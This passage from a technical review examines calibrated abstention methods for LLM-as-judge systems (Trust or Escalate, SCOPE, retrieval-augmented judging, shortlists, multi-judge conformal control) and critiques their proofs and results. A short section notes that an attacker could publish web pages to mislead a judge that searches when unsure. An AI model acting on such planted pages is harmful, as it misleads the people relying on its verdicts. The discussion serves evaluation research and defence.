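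The bound is informative about the trade-off but weaker as a guarantee. It assumes independent training pairs, while the experiments form 5,000 pairs from about 3,000 examples, so many pairs share an example. It also limits how often the score misranks a pair, not the error rate among accepted verdicts, for which a user still needs a separate calibration step.

In the experiments, the learned score ranked verdicts better than Simulated Annotators for every judge and dataset. With Qwen2.5-72B on AlpacaEval, the AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.706. A version without the margin reached 0.659, so about half of this gain came from training a network at all. Besides the extra prompts, the method needs about 3,000 additional training examples for each dataset, six times as many as the calibration set. Jin and colleagues do not test what calibrating on the same number of labels would achieve.

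### What happened with newer judges

The same paper reruns the cascade with newer models. One cascade uses Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, and the other uses Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. The newest, GPT-OSS-120B, is an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, so the rerun does not cover the strongest judges of 2026. As in Jung and colleagues' design, the rerun uses 500 calibration cases, δ = 0.10 and 1,000 random splits, with a target agreement of 85%.

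Jin and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for Simulated Annotators over plain predictive probability than Jung and colleagues had in the original experiments. For Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, the AUROC gain was 0.002, compared with 0.175 originally. Across five open-weight judges, the gain was between 0.07 and 0.10 on HH-RLHF and between -0.01 and 0.03 on the other three datasets. The size of the gain seems to depend on the data and on details of the prompts.

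The results for the full cascades are more troubling. Each cell again gives the coverage, then the share of runs that met the target.

| First two judges (GPT-OSS-120B is third) | Dataset | Simulated Annotators | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B | AlpacaEval | 34.1% / 90.8% | 38.4% / 94.8% |
| | HH-RLHF | 31.0% / 46.9% | 36.9% / 51.6% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 51.8% / 90.2% | 56.4% / 92.7% |
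| | TL;DR | 45.8% / 73.6% | 47.6% / 79.2% |
| Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B | AlpacaEval | 52.6% / 72.8% | 54.5% / 82.1% |
| | HH-RLHF | 42.5% / 37.0% | 47.2% / 42.8% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 84.8% / 74.0% | 85.2% / 77.9% |
| | TL;DR | 58.9% / 59.0% | 58.9% / 64.3% |

With either score, the cascade's success rate fell below the promised 90% in six of eight settings. Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to confidence scores that do not track error, and note that their own score reduces these failures. But a poor score should lower the coverage, as explained above, and leave the success rate at 90% or more. Random splits of one dataset make the calibration and test cases exchangeable, so the theorem should apply.

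A result for predictive probability is the clearest sign that something else went wrong. On HH-RLHF, the cascade that starts with Llama3-8B had an average coverage of 58.6% with this score and met the target in none of the 1,000 runs. For coverage to average 58.6%, at least 586 runs must have accepted some verdicts, and all of these missed the target. Under the theorem, at most about 100 runs should do so, and chance variation in the test sets is far too small to explain the rest.

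Part of the shortfall in the other settings may come from how the researchers count runs in which the cascade accepts nothing. Such a run cannot violate the guarantee, but Jung and colleagues appear to count it as a failure, since their Chatbot Arena results list a success rate of zero for a Mistral-7B judge with zero coverage. If the rerun does the same, some of its success rates are too low. This way of counting cannot explain the HH-RLHF result, so the experiment must have departed from the theorem's conditions. For example, the search may have continued past a failed test, or the calibration cases may have differed from the test cases in a way the paper does not mention.

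The rerun therefore does not refute the guarantee, but it is a reason to check an implementation for faults before relying on it. A user can do this by setting aside some labelled cases, running the finished cascade on them and counting the mistakes among the accepted verdicts.

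## SCOPE: bounding the average error of accepted verdicts

The high-probability guarantee of Trust or Escalate reduces coverage because every threshold has to allow for an unlucky calibration set. SCOPE (Selective Conformal Optimized Pairwise Evaluation), which Badshah and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives up that guarantee to accept more verdicts. It uses a single judge to pick the better of two answers and aims to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts at or below α on average.

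SCOPE combines a new confidence score with a new rule for choosing the threshold. The score improves on a single probability with little extra computation. The rule performs well in the experiments, but the proof of its guarantee has a gap. A simple counterexample shows that the guarantee is false as stated.

### Asking in both orders

LLM judges often favour an answer because of its position, for example because it comes first. Bidirectional Preference Entropy (BPE) reduces this bias by showing the judge the same pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Let p₁ be the probability the judge gives to answer A when A comes first, and p₂ the probability it gives to A when A comes second. BPE averages the two and takes the entropy:

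$$\bar p = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}, \qquad s(x) = -\big[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\big].$$

The verdict is A if the average is above one half and B if it is below. The entropy s is an uncertainty score, so a higher value means less confidence. It is 0 when the average is 0 or 1 and peaks at about 0.693 when the average is one half.

Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.96 when A comes first, but only 0.30 when A comes second. The average is 0.63, so the verdict is still A, but the entropy is 0.66, close to the maximum, and SCOPE will probably abstain. With the first order alone, the entropy would have been 0.17 and the verdict would have seemed safe.

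Entropy falls steadily as the larger of p̄ and 1 − p̄ rises, so a cut-off on the entropy accepts exactly the same verdicts as a threshold on that larger probability. Any benefit of BPE therefore comes from the averaging. Averaging loses some information, because a judge that gives A a probability of 0.63 in both orders gets the same score as the judge above. BPE can only reveal mistakes that depend on order. If a judge prefers the longer answer wherever it appears, it will give that answer a high probability in both orders, and the verdict will look reliable.

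Badshah and colleagues tested BPE with four open-weight judges on MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. It ranked verdicts better than the probability from a single order in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, but the AUROC gain ranged from 0.001 to 0.073. Qwen2.5-14B gained the most, while Llama-3.1-70B gained less than 0.01 on every benchmark. The second pass also made the verdicts more accurate, by 0.1 to 5 percentage points.

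BPE did much better than Simulated Annotators in the same tests. On the three benchmarks, its AUROC was between 0.685 and 0.809 for the two smaller Qwen judges, compared with 0.594 to 0.689 for Simulated Annotators. But Badshah and colleagues tested a slightly different score from the one Jung and colleagues proposed. The original averages the probabilities from five prompts, whereas their version counts five votes and uses the majority's share, which can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. This produces many ties, which make verdicts hard to rank. Even the plain probability from a single prompt beat this version in all six comparisons, so the result is little evidence about how well the original score works.

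The comparison of the complete methods has the same weakness. With a 10% target on MT-Bench, Trust or Escalate covered 17% to 23% of cases and SCOPE covered 25% to 54%. The two differed in their confidence score, threshold rule and kind of guarantee, so the test cannot show how much each difference contributed to the gap in coverage.

### The error budget

SCOPE chooses its threshold by keeping a running budget over the calibration set. Each accepted correct verdict adds −α, each accepted error adds 1 − α, and an abstention adds nothing. With E_i = 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and c for the confidence score, a threshold λ qualifies if

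$$\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)\ge\lambda} (E_i - \alpha) \;\le\; -1.$$

SCOPE uses the most lenient threshold that qualifies, and abstains on everything if none does.

At α = 0.10, ten correct verdicts bring the sum to −1 and are enough to qualify. An error adds 0.9, which takes nine more correct verdicts to offset. If a threshold accepts n calibration verdicts and e of them are wrong, the condition simplifies to

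$$\frac{e+1}{n} \le \alpha,$$

so the observed error rate has to meet the target even with one extra error in the count.

SCOPE's rule is much more permissive than the exact binomial bound. Among 100 accepted verdicts, SCOPE allows nine errors at a 10% target, while the binomial bound with δ = 0.10 allows five. With no errors, a threshold qualifies under SCOPE after 10 accepted verdicts for a target of 10%, 20 for 5% and 100 for 1%, while the binomial bound requires 22, 45 and 230. SCOPE also checks every threshold, whereas fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure, so SCOPE will use a lenient threshold that qualifies even if a stricter one fails. This raises coverage, but it also gives a bad threshold more chances to qualify by chance.

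Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) developed the rule in *LEC* (linear expectation constraints) for models that answer questions. The accepted error rate is a ratio, which is awkward to control, but it is at most α exactly when the expected budget entry of a new case is at most zero. The problem therefore reduces to controlling an ordinary average. The −1 is meant to cover the new case, whose entry can be at most 1 − α.

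### Results at a 10% target

Badshah and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs from each benchmark, leaving out ties. They randomly split these into 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test cases, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives average results for α = 0.10. "Always rules" is the error rate of a judge that sees each pair in one order and never abstains. The SCOPE columns give coverage, then the error rate among accepted verdicts.

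| Judge | MT-Bench: always rules | MT-Bench: SCOPE | RewardBench: always rules | RewardBench: SCOPE | Chatbot Arena: always rules | Chatbot Arena: SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 24.6% / 9.7% | 24.3% | 59.4% / 9.9% | 24.9% | 43.0% / 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% | 50.4% / 9.8% | 15.0% | 89.2% / 9.9% | 22.1% | 46.6% / 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% | 50.2% / 9.9% | 12.0% | 98.3% / 9.8% | 21.9% | 55.1% / 9.9% |
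| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% | 54.3% / 9.8% | 13.4% | 93.5% / 9.9% | 19.8% | 58.3% / 9.9% |

The average error rate is just below the target everywhere. Qwen2.5-32B can keep 98.3% of its verdicts on RewardBench because its error rate there is already close to the 10% target. It is wrong on only 10.6% of pairs when it sees both orders and never abstains. Stricter targets require far more abstention. With a 5% target on MT-Bench, coverage falls to 1.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.2% for Llama-3.1-70B.

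Badshah and colleagues also report that SCOPE accepts up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler baselines. That figure is for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, where a rule that only requires the observed error rate to meet the target accepted 10.2% of verdicts. But that rule used the probability from a single response order. Every threshold that satisfies SCOPE's condition also satisfies this looser one, so with the same scores the rule would accept at least as many verdicts as SCOPE. The gain must therefore come from BPE.

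Two other benchmarks were harder. JudgeBench contains pairs that test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and PKU-SafeRLHF contains pairs that people compared for safety. At α = 0.10, Qwen2.5-7B covered 2.3% of JudgeBench and Qwen2.5-14B covered 11.4%. On PKU-SafeRLHF they covered 13.9% and 20.0%, which leaves at least four fifths of the comparisons to be settled some other way. Their average error rates there were 9.5% and 9.4%. BPE did not help much on PKU-SafeRLHF either. Its AUROC was 0.648 for the 7B judge and 0.689 for the 14B judge, compared with 0.671 and 0.688 for the probability from a single order.

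The PKU-SafeRLHF results also show how much the error rate can vary around its average. For the 7B judge, the error rate among accepted verdicts had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across splits, so a rate of 13% in a single split would not be unusual. About 2.5 points of that deviation is the noise expected from a test set with only about 140 accepted verdicts, and the rest reflects differences between the thresholds.

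Majority voting can also reduce errors. In another test, the judge answered five times with some randomness, and the majority answer became the verdict. Qwen2.5-14B was then right on 90.9% of RewardBench pairs, which meets the 10% error target without any abstention, and Qwen2.5-7B was right on 89.6%. Badshah and colleagues dismiss the method because the size of the majority was no better than chance as a confidence score in five of six tests (AUROC of 0.5 or less). But a user who cares about both errors and coverage would want to know whether majority verdicts can be combined with a better confidence score.

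### The gap in the proof

The proof tries to show that the expected budget entry of the next case is at most zero. Let L_i(λ) be the entry of case i at threshold λ, and let λ̂ be the threshold that SCOPE chooses from n calibration cases. The key step is the equation

$$E\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] = E\Big[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(\hat\lambda)\Big],$$

which means that the new case does as well, on average, as all n + 1 cases together. The rest is easy. The calibration entries sum to at most −1 and the new entry is less than 1, so the total is negative.

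The equation would be true if the threshold depended on all n + 1 cases in the same way, but it depends only on the calibration cases. Badshah and colleagues correctly point out that reordering those cases does not change the threshold. But swapping one of them with the new case can. SCOPE picks a threshold at which the calibration verdicts look good. The new case has no influence on that choice, so its verdict will tend to look worse.

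The following counterexample does not come from any of the papers. Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time whatever its confidence, all cases are independent, and α = 0.10. When the calibration verdicts are sorted from most to least confident, the first ten are all correct with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, and a threshold just below the tenth then qualifies. Other sequences also qualify, such as 19 correct verdicts among the first 20, so SCOPE accepts some verdicts in about 16% of large calibration sets. Wherever it puts the threshold, 20% of the new verdicts above it are wrong. The expected number of accepted errors divided by the expected number of accepted verdicts is therefore 20%, twice the supposed maximum.

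The two sides of the equation have opposite signs in an example with ten calibration cases, which is small enough to check by hand. A threshold qualifies only if all ten verdicts are correct, and SCOPE then accepts every new case. The entry of a new case averages 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the left side is 0.107 × 0.1, or about +0.011. On the right, the calibration entries add up to −1, so the average over all eleven cases is (−1 + 0.1)/11, or about −0.082, and multiplying by 0.107 gives about −0.009.

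Exchangeability holds in this example, so exchangeability alone does not guarantee the stated bound. Replacing the −1 with a larger margin would not help. Every threshold for this judge has an accepted error rate of 20%, so any rule that ever accepts a verdict breaks the bound. No finite calibration set can rule out such a judge with certainty, because the judge could get every calibration verdict right by luck. Without further assumptions, the only rule that satisfies the bound for every judge is one that always abstains.

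The other guarantees avoid this problem. Under a high-probability guarantee, a bad threshold can pass with probability δ. The joint error rate does not count abstentions as errors, so a judge that rarely accepts a verdict can satisfy a bound on it.

### Where the step came from

Badshah and colleagues take the equation from LEC, and Wang and colleagues attribute it to conformal risk control. But the original proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues applies the symmetry argument only to a threshold computed from all n + 1 cases. The proof needs a monotone loss to extend the result to the threshold computed from n cases.

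The budget entries are not monotone, because an entry rises when a stricter threshold turns a correct verdict into an abstention. Badshah and colleagues note that a threshold can fail while a more lenient one qualifies, but they do not discuss how this affects the proof.

LEC also covers a pair of models, where the second receives the cases that the first declines. It chooses both thresholds together from the pairs that satisfy the budget. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, adding Llama-3.1-8B as a second model raised the coverage of Qwen2.5-3B from 20.3% to 33.9% at a 5% target. But the proof for two models repeats the same step, and searching over pairs of thresholds makes it more likely that one qualifies by chance. Suppose both models are wrong 20% of the time and their confidence scores are unrelated. At a 10% target, the ten most confident verdicts of either model can be enough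 to qualify if all ten are correct. The probability that this happens for at least one model is about 20%, compared with 10.7% when there is only one.

### Why the measured error rates can still be right

The gap in the proof does not invalidate the measurements. With 1,000 calibration cases and about 50% coverage, the threshold is based on about 500 accepted verdicts, so chance has little effect on the measured error rate.

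SCOPE usually stops where the observed error rate on the calibration set is about α − 1/n, where n is the number of accepted verdicts. That is 9.8% for 500 verdicts and 9.6% for the 246 that Qwen2.5-7B accepts on MT-Bench. The published error rates on the test sets were 9.8% to 9.9% and 9.7%, respectively. By this rough comparison, choosing the threshold on the calibration set made the error rate there look too low by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

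An informative confidence score helps too. If most errors have low confidence, the error rate among accepted verdicts passes 10% at a fairly clear confidence threshold, and SCOPE chooses a threshold close to it in most splits. In the counterexample, confidence carries no information, so the judge accepts verdicts only when the calibration set happens to contain unusually few errors.

The bound is thus most likely to fail when scores are weak, labels are few or targets are strict. The published averages are also least informative in these settings, because Badshah and colleagues appear to count a run that accepts nothing as having an error rate of zero. One of their tables reports zero error at zero coverage. If runs are counted this way, the judge in the counterexample would have an average error rate of about 3%, even though one in five of its accepted verdicts is wrong.

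This matters for SCOPE's claim that 50 calibration cases are enough to control the error. With 50 cases, Qwen2.5-7B had an average error rate of 5.7% on MT-Bench and a coverage of 18.9%. If half of the runs accepted nothing and were counted as having zero error, the error rate in the other half averaged 11.4%. The same judge's average error rate on JudgeBench, 5.2% at a coverage of 2.3%, may be understated for the same reason. A better test would divide the total number of errors across all runs by the total number of accepted verdicts, which is the quantity the theorem bounds.

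### Bounds with an allowance

Work on losses that can rise or fall as the threshold changes offers weaker bounds, which include an allowance for the choice of threshold. Angelopoulos bases his bound on how far the threshold moves when one case is removed from the calibration set. He tested a rule similar to SCOPE's, but without the −1 margin, on an image classifier with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimated allowance was 0.006, and the accuracy of the accepted predictions was just under 90%. This fits the pattern in SCOPE's results.

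However, another independent check shows that his formula for accepted verdicts needs a correction. The theorem behind it limits the average loss over all cases, including abstentions. Turning this into a limit on the accepted error rate requires dividing the allowance by the coverage, which the published formula doesn't do. Without that division, the formula would contradict the counterexample, where the allowance shrinks towards zero as the calibration set grows but the accepted error rate stays at 20%. With α = 0.10, 500 calibration cases and a coverage of 25%, each position that the threshold is expected to move weakens the guarantee by about 1.4 percentage points, rather than the 0.36 given by the published formula.

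*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* gives a bound that does not depend on how stable the threshold is. It assumes independent cases and a list of m candidate thresholds fixed in advance. The average loss can then exceed the target by an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{n}},$$

and the paper proves that, for this selection rule, the worst case really is of that order. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 calibration cases, the excess is at most 0.056. At a coverage of 50%, dividing by the coverage doubles this to about 0.11, so the bound only ensures an accepted error rate below about 21% for a 10% target. This is a long way from the 9.8% that SCOPE achieved in practice.

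A user who needs a firm guarantee can combine BPE with the exact binomial bound and fixed-sequence testing, since these work with any confidence score. The results in LEC give an idea of how many correct answers the user would lose by doing so. Wang and colleagues compared their budget rule with one based on the binomial bound, using the same uncertainty scores for both. At a 10% target on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended questions, the budget rule accepted a larger share of the correct answers, by at most about eight percentage points across eight models. For Qwen2.5-3B, it accepted 60%, compared with 52% under the binomial bound.

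### Limits of the method

Badshah and colleagues name the exchangeability assumption as SCOPE's main limitation and measure what happens when it fails. When they calibrated on RewardBench and tested on the harder MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena, the error rate among accepted verdicts was between 14.9% and 20.3%, against a target of 10%. The judges missed the target without being attacked, because the calibration cases were easier than the test cases. When they calibrated on either of the harder benchmarks and tested on RewardBench, the error rate was between 3.5% and 6.7%, so the judges abstained more than they needed to.

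Errors in the calibration labels also affect SCOPE's threshold. Flipping 5% of the labels at random cut the coverage of Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench from 54.8% to 14.7%, while the error rate against the correct labels fell to 5.3%. Random flips make the judge look less accurate than it is, so SCOPE sets a stricter threshold. Labels that share the judge's biases would make the threshold too lenient. For example, if the judge and the annotators both favour longer answers, the mistakes this causes would be counted as correct verdicts.

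BPE needs two passes per pair. It also needs the judge's token probabilities, so it can't be used with models that return only text. In the experiments, the judges had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, so that the probabilities could be read from the first token. The results may not carry over to judges that reason before they decide.

SCOPE covers only pairwise verdicts because BPE requires reversing the order of two answers. The budget rule needs only a confidence score and a record of which verdicts were right, so it can also be applied to a judge that labels single answers safe or harmful. The confidence score would then have to come from a source other than BPE, and the rule would still lack a valid proof.

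## Three designs that do more than accept or refuse

When a judge abstains, the user gets back only the undecided case. Three papers from August 2026 propose designs that do more with doubtful cases. In the first, the judge searches the web before abstaining. In the second, it narrows a field of candidates to a shortlist. The third pools the votes of several judges so that fewer cases stay doubtful. All three designs come with a proof, but each proof covers less than a quick reading suggests.

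### Searching the web before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by the same three researchers as SCOPE, deals with factual questions. A model answers a question, and the judge rules the answer true or false without seeing the correct one. The system works in three steps:

1. The judge rules from its own knowledge. Its uncertainty score is the entropy of the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". If the score is at or below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
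2. Otherwise, the system puts the question to a web search engine and adds the top three results to the judge's prompt. The judge rules again, and a second threshold decides whether this verdict stands.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains.

To calibrate the thresholds, the researchers run both passes on every calibration case. For each pair of thresholds, they count the accepted verdicts and the mistakes among them. They choose the pair with the highest coverage among those whose exact binomial bound on the error rate is within the target. This is intended to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts within the target with probability at least 95% (δ = 0.05).

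The experiments used 2,000 questions from each of four question-answering datasets, half of them for calibration, and were repeated over 100 random splits. The judges were four open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers with a 20% target. The last column gives the coverage after a correction explained below.

| Dataset | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Accepted error rate with search | Coverage with search, corrected |
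|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 16% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 18% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 18% | 30% |

On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the judge was right 44% of the time from its own knowledge and 88% of the time with search results. The 12% error rate with search is already below the 20% target, so the judge doesn't need to abstain. A judge that always searches would therefore do just as well on PopQA, but the paper does not include one as a baseline. The first pass mainly reduces the number of searches. With the same target on TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of cases without searching, but Qwen3-4B settled only 9%.

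Most of the gain in coverage on HotpotQA came from the wording of the second prompt, not from the search results. In one control, the judge received that prompt with the space for evidence left empty. Its coverage was 57%, compared with 5% for the first prompt alone and 74% with real search results. The paper's text reports coverage of 7% or less for the controls without search, which contradicts its table.

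Another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced the reference labels by comparing each answer with the correct one on file, so the guarantee is about agreement with that model. When the researchers required an exact match in wording instead, the coverage of Qwen3-14B on NQ-Open fell from 81% to 11%, because many correct answers counted as wrong.

### Whether the guarantee survives a second threshold

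*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* claims that its guarantee extends to two thresholds without further assumptions. This is true if the user fixes both thresholds in advance, because whether the system accepts a case and whether it gets the case wrong then depend only on that case. The number of mistakes among accepted verdicts therefore follows a binomial distribution, as it does with one threshold.

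But the method does not fix the thresholds in advance. With 1,000 calibration cases, each threshold can take up to 1,000 values, so there are up to a million pairs and many chances for a bad pair to pass by luck. The proof does not cover the chosen pair, a limitation acknowledged in the paper's appendix.

The appendix includes a Bonferroni correction over all the pairs, which divides δ by a million. Suppose a pair accepts all 1,000 calibration cases and the target is 20%. If it were the only pair, it would pass with an observed error rate of up to about 17.8%. With the correction, the limit is about 13.5%. That is why the corrected coverage in the table stays high on PopQA, where the judge makes few mistakes, but drops sharply on NQ-Open. At a 10% target, the correction reduces coverage from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA and from 87% to zero on PopQA.

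The researchers use the uncorrected thresholds in their main experiments because the measured error rates stayed within the target. But they report averages over 100 splits, which do not show whether 95% of the splits met the target. They also argue that the correction is far too strict, since neighbouring pairs of thresholds accept almost the same cases. This is plausible, but they do not prove that a milder correction would be enough.

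A user can avoid the problem by calibrating the passes one after the other, as Trust or Escalate does with the judges in its cascade. The guarantee then covers the thresholds the system uses, although reusing one calibration set raises a small question.

### Web pages as a way in

The proof also assumes that the same question always retrieves the same evidence, which is not true of the web. To test the effect, the researchers repeated their searches about three months later. On HotpotQA, the average overlap between the old and new top three pages was 0.40 (the number of shared pages divided by the number of distinct ones). With the old thresholds and a 20% error target, the error rate stayed at 18% and coverage fell only from 74% to 72%.

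This is good evidence about ordinary change, in which some pages replace others of similar quality, but it is no evidence about pages written to mislead the judge. An attacker would only need to publish a page that the search engine returns for the question, and would not need access to the judge, its instructions or the answer it is judging. The system searches when the judge is unsure, which is probably when outside text influences it most.

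The second threshold offers limited protection. Search results made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, and the threshold can turn these into abstentions. But a page that clearly supports a false answer will probably make the judge more certain. Even honest sources can lead to errors when they disagree. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judges that confidently pick one side when the evidence both supports and refutes a claim, and a rule based only on confidence cannot detect this error. According to earlier work cited in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), large models with insufficient context also tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining.

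### A shortlist before a winner

The methods so far judge one answer or compare two. Choosing the best of ten answers is harder, but a judge that cannot pick the winner may still be able to rule out most of the others. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the task into two stages. The first produces a shortlist that should contain the human's favourite. The second picks a winner from the shortlist, but only if the judge's confidence passes a calibrated threshold.

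Suppose each of 99 calibration cases has four candidate answers. The judge scores each candidate by its average probability over the Simulated Annotators prompts. The human's favourite ranks first in 62 cases, second in 30, third in 5 and fourth in 2.

For the first stage, the user allows the shortlist to miss the favourite in 10% of cases. The rule sorts the 99 ranks and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. That rank is 2, so every shortlist contains the judge's top two candidates. By the standard conformal argument, the favourite of a new case is on the list with probability at least 90%, on average over calibration sets.

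The second stage uses the 92 calibration cases in which the favourite made the shortlist. Its confidence score is the margin between the top two candidates. The user sets the threshold by fixed-sequence testing with the exact binomial bound. Let ε be the error rate allowed at this stage, here 10%, with δ = 0.10. Suppose 52 of the 92 cases have a margin of at least 0.20, and 2 of those 52 verdicts are wrong. The 0.20 threshold passes because a judge with a 10% error rate would make two or fewer mistakes in 52 verdicts only 9.7% of the time, which is below δ.

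A new case has probabilities of 0.46, 0.38, 0.10 and 0.06. The margin is 0.08, so the system returns the first two candidates without choosing between them. If the probabilities were 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the margin would be 0.55 and the system would name the first candidate.

The promised agreement is the product of the two stages, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Out of 100 named winners, up to 10 may come from a shortlist without the favourite, and up to 9 of the other 90 may be the wrong choice. A user who wants at most 10% errors in total has to divide that budget, and the example shows how awkward this can be:

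| Misses allowed in stage one | Shortlist length | Errors allowed in stage two (ε) | Accepted verdicts needed if none is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2 | 2.2% | 105 |
| 5% | 3 | 5.3% | 43 |
| 2% | 4 | 8.2% | 28 |

The first division fails because the second stage has only 92 calibration cases. The last division keeps all four candidates on the shortlist, so the first stage's 2% is wasted. Only the middle division helps, and it removes just one candidate.

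### What the product leaves out

Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the favourite is missing from the shortlist no more often when the system names a winner than across all cases. The first stage limits only the rate across all cases. Suppose the system names a winner in a quarter of cases. If the 10% of cases with a missing favourite all fell in that quarter, the favourite would be missing in 40% of the cases where the system names a winner.

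Li and colleagues therefore assume that the favourite does not become more likely to be missing from the list as the margin rises. This held on their data in every setting they report, with a miss rate below 1% at high margins. The check covers only those datasets, and an attacker could break the pattern with an answer that the judge strongly prefers and that pushes the human's favourite off the list.

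The first stage's guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, while the second stage's is a high-probability bound. The product of the two is stated to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, but an unlucky calibration set could make the shortlist too short without the second stage detecting it.

A simpler rule avoids both problems. The user fixes the shortlist length on separate cases, keeps all the calibration cases in the second stage, and counts a missing favourite as a mistake. The binomial bound then applies directly to the winners the system names, and the 19% budget doesn't have to be split.

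### How far the shortlist helped

Li and colleagues tested the method on four preference datasets with 5, 10 or 20 candidates per case. Each combination had about 3,000 cases, half of them for calibration, and they repeated every test on 1,000 random splits. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-120B with ten candidates and a target agreement of 81%. Both methods use the margin between the two highest average probabilities. The one-stage method applies it to all ten candidates and allows an error rate of 19%.

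| | TL;DR | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement if the judge never abstains | 58% | 54% | 60% | 57% |
| One stage: coverage / agreement | 52% / 83% | 46% / 81% | 54% / 85% | 51% / 83% |
| One stage: runs that met the target | 71.8% | 66.3% | 74.6% | 70.4% |
| Two stages: coverage / agreement | 63% / 87% | 57% / 86% | 65% / 88% | 62% / 87% |
| Two stages: runs that met the target | 93.4% | 91.8% | 94.3% | 92.7% |

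The figures for the two-stage method, which are better on every measure, do not fit the procedure as described. The shortlists must contain at least two candidates, since the judge's first choice is the favourite in at most 60% of cases, so the top two on a shortlist are also the top two of all ten candidates. Both methods therefore always pick the same winner with the same margin, and can differ only in their thresholds.

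On Chatbot Arena, the one-stage method gives 460 verdicts per 1,000 cases, about 373 of them right. The two-stage method gives 570, about 490 of them right. The two-stage method therefore adds 110 verdicts but 117 right ones, which is impossible, and the same problem appears in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Perhaps the experiment rescaled the probabilities within each shortlist, as the paper does for a more elaborate score, which would change the margins.

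The one-stage results are suspicious on their own. They come from fixed-sequence testing with a valid bound, which should meet the target in about 90% of runs, or slightly fewer when the test set is small. In the worst setting, which used the highest average probability as its confidence score, the accepted verdicts of Llama-3-8B averaged 74% agreement against a target of 81%. Li and colleagues blame confidence scores that do not track error. Jin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the paper by Li and colleagues, gave the same explanation for the failures in their rerun of Trust or Escalate, and it is insufficient here for the same reason.

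The reference labels also have a weakness. The datasets contain human choices between pairs of answers, so the researchers built larger sets from them and had other models write extra answers where there were too few. The "favourite" is the answer that humans preferred most often in the original pairs. Nobody compared it with the added answers, some of which may be better.

A shortlist is still useful to whoever reviews the doubtful cases, because reading two answers takes less time than reading ten. But the experiments don't establish that it also lets the judge settle more cases alone.

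### Several judges with one budget

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, combine three judges that each choose the better of two replies. A judge's score is the probability it assigns to reply A being better, minus one half. The judge votes for A if the score is above its threshold λ and for B if the score is below −λ. Otherwise, it abstains. The panel gives a verdict only if at least two judges vote for the same reply.

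A shared threshold works badly when the judges are different models. One model may need a threshold of only 0.05 to be reliable while another needs 0.20. With a shared threshold of 0.20, the first model almost never votes. The proposed method, MC³, handles this in two steps:

1. For each judge separately, find the lowest threshold at which its wrong votes make up at most α of all calibration cases.
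2. Multiply all the thresholds by a common factor t, and use conformal risk control to find the smallest t at which the panel's verdicts satisfy the target.

If the first step gives 0.05, 0.20 and 0.10 and the second gives t = 1.5, the final thresholds are 0.075, 0.30 and 0.15.

The second step is necessary because three judges that each meet the error target can still miss it when they vote as a panel. If each judge is wrong on 10% of cases and exactly two judges share every mistake, the majority is wrong on 15%. When Cheng and colleagues used the thresholds from the first step without rescaling them, the panel was wrong on 11.8% to 15.4% of all cases, against a target of 10%.

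MC³ counts an abstention as zero loss, so it bounds the **joint error rate**, on average over calibration sets. Cheng and colleagues call the target "an exact error rate", which is true only if the denominator includes abstentions. On MSC, a set of long-running social chats, MC³ had 46.2% coverage at a 10% target, so the bound allows about 22% (0.10 / 0.462) of the accepted verdicts to be wrong.

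The table shows the results for majority voting with a shared threshold. Besides MSC, the tests used ESConv, which contains emotional-support conversations, and DREAM, which contains dialogues from English exams. The accepted error rate in the fifth column is the joint error rate divided by the coverage.

| Panel | Dataset | Coverage | Joint error rate | Accepted error rate | Error rate without abstention |
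|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, three prompts | ESConv | 97.3% | 9.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| | MSC | 49.5% | 9.7% | 19.6% | 26.8% |
| | DREAM | 56.6% | 8.2% | 14.5% | 24.5% |
| Three models | ESConv | 84.6% | 9.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| | MSC | 36.4% | 8.3% | 22.8% | 32.3% |
| | DREAM | 44.9% | 8.9% | 19.8% | 27.5% |

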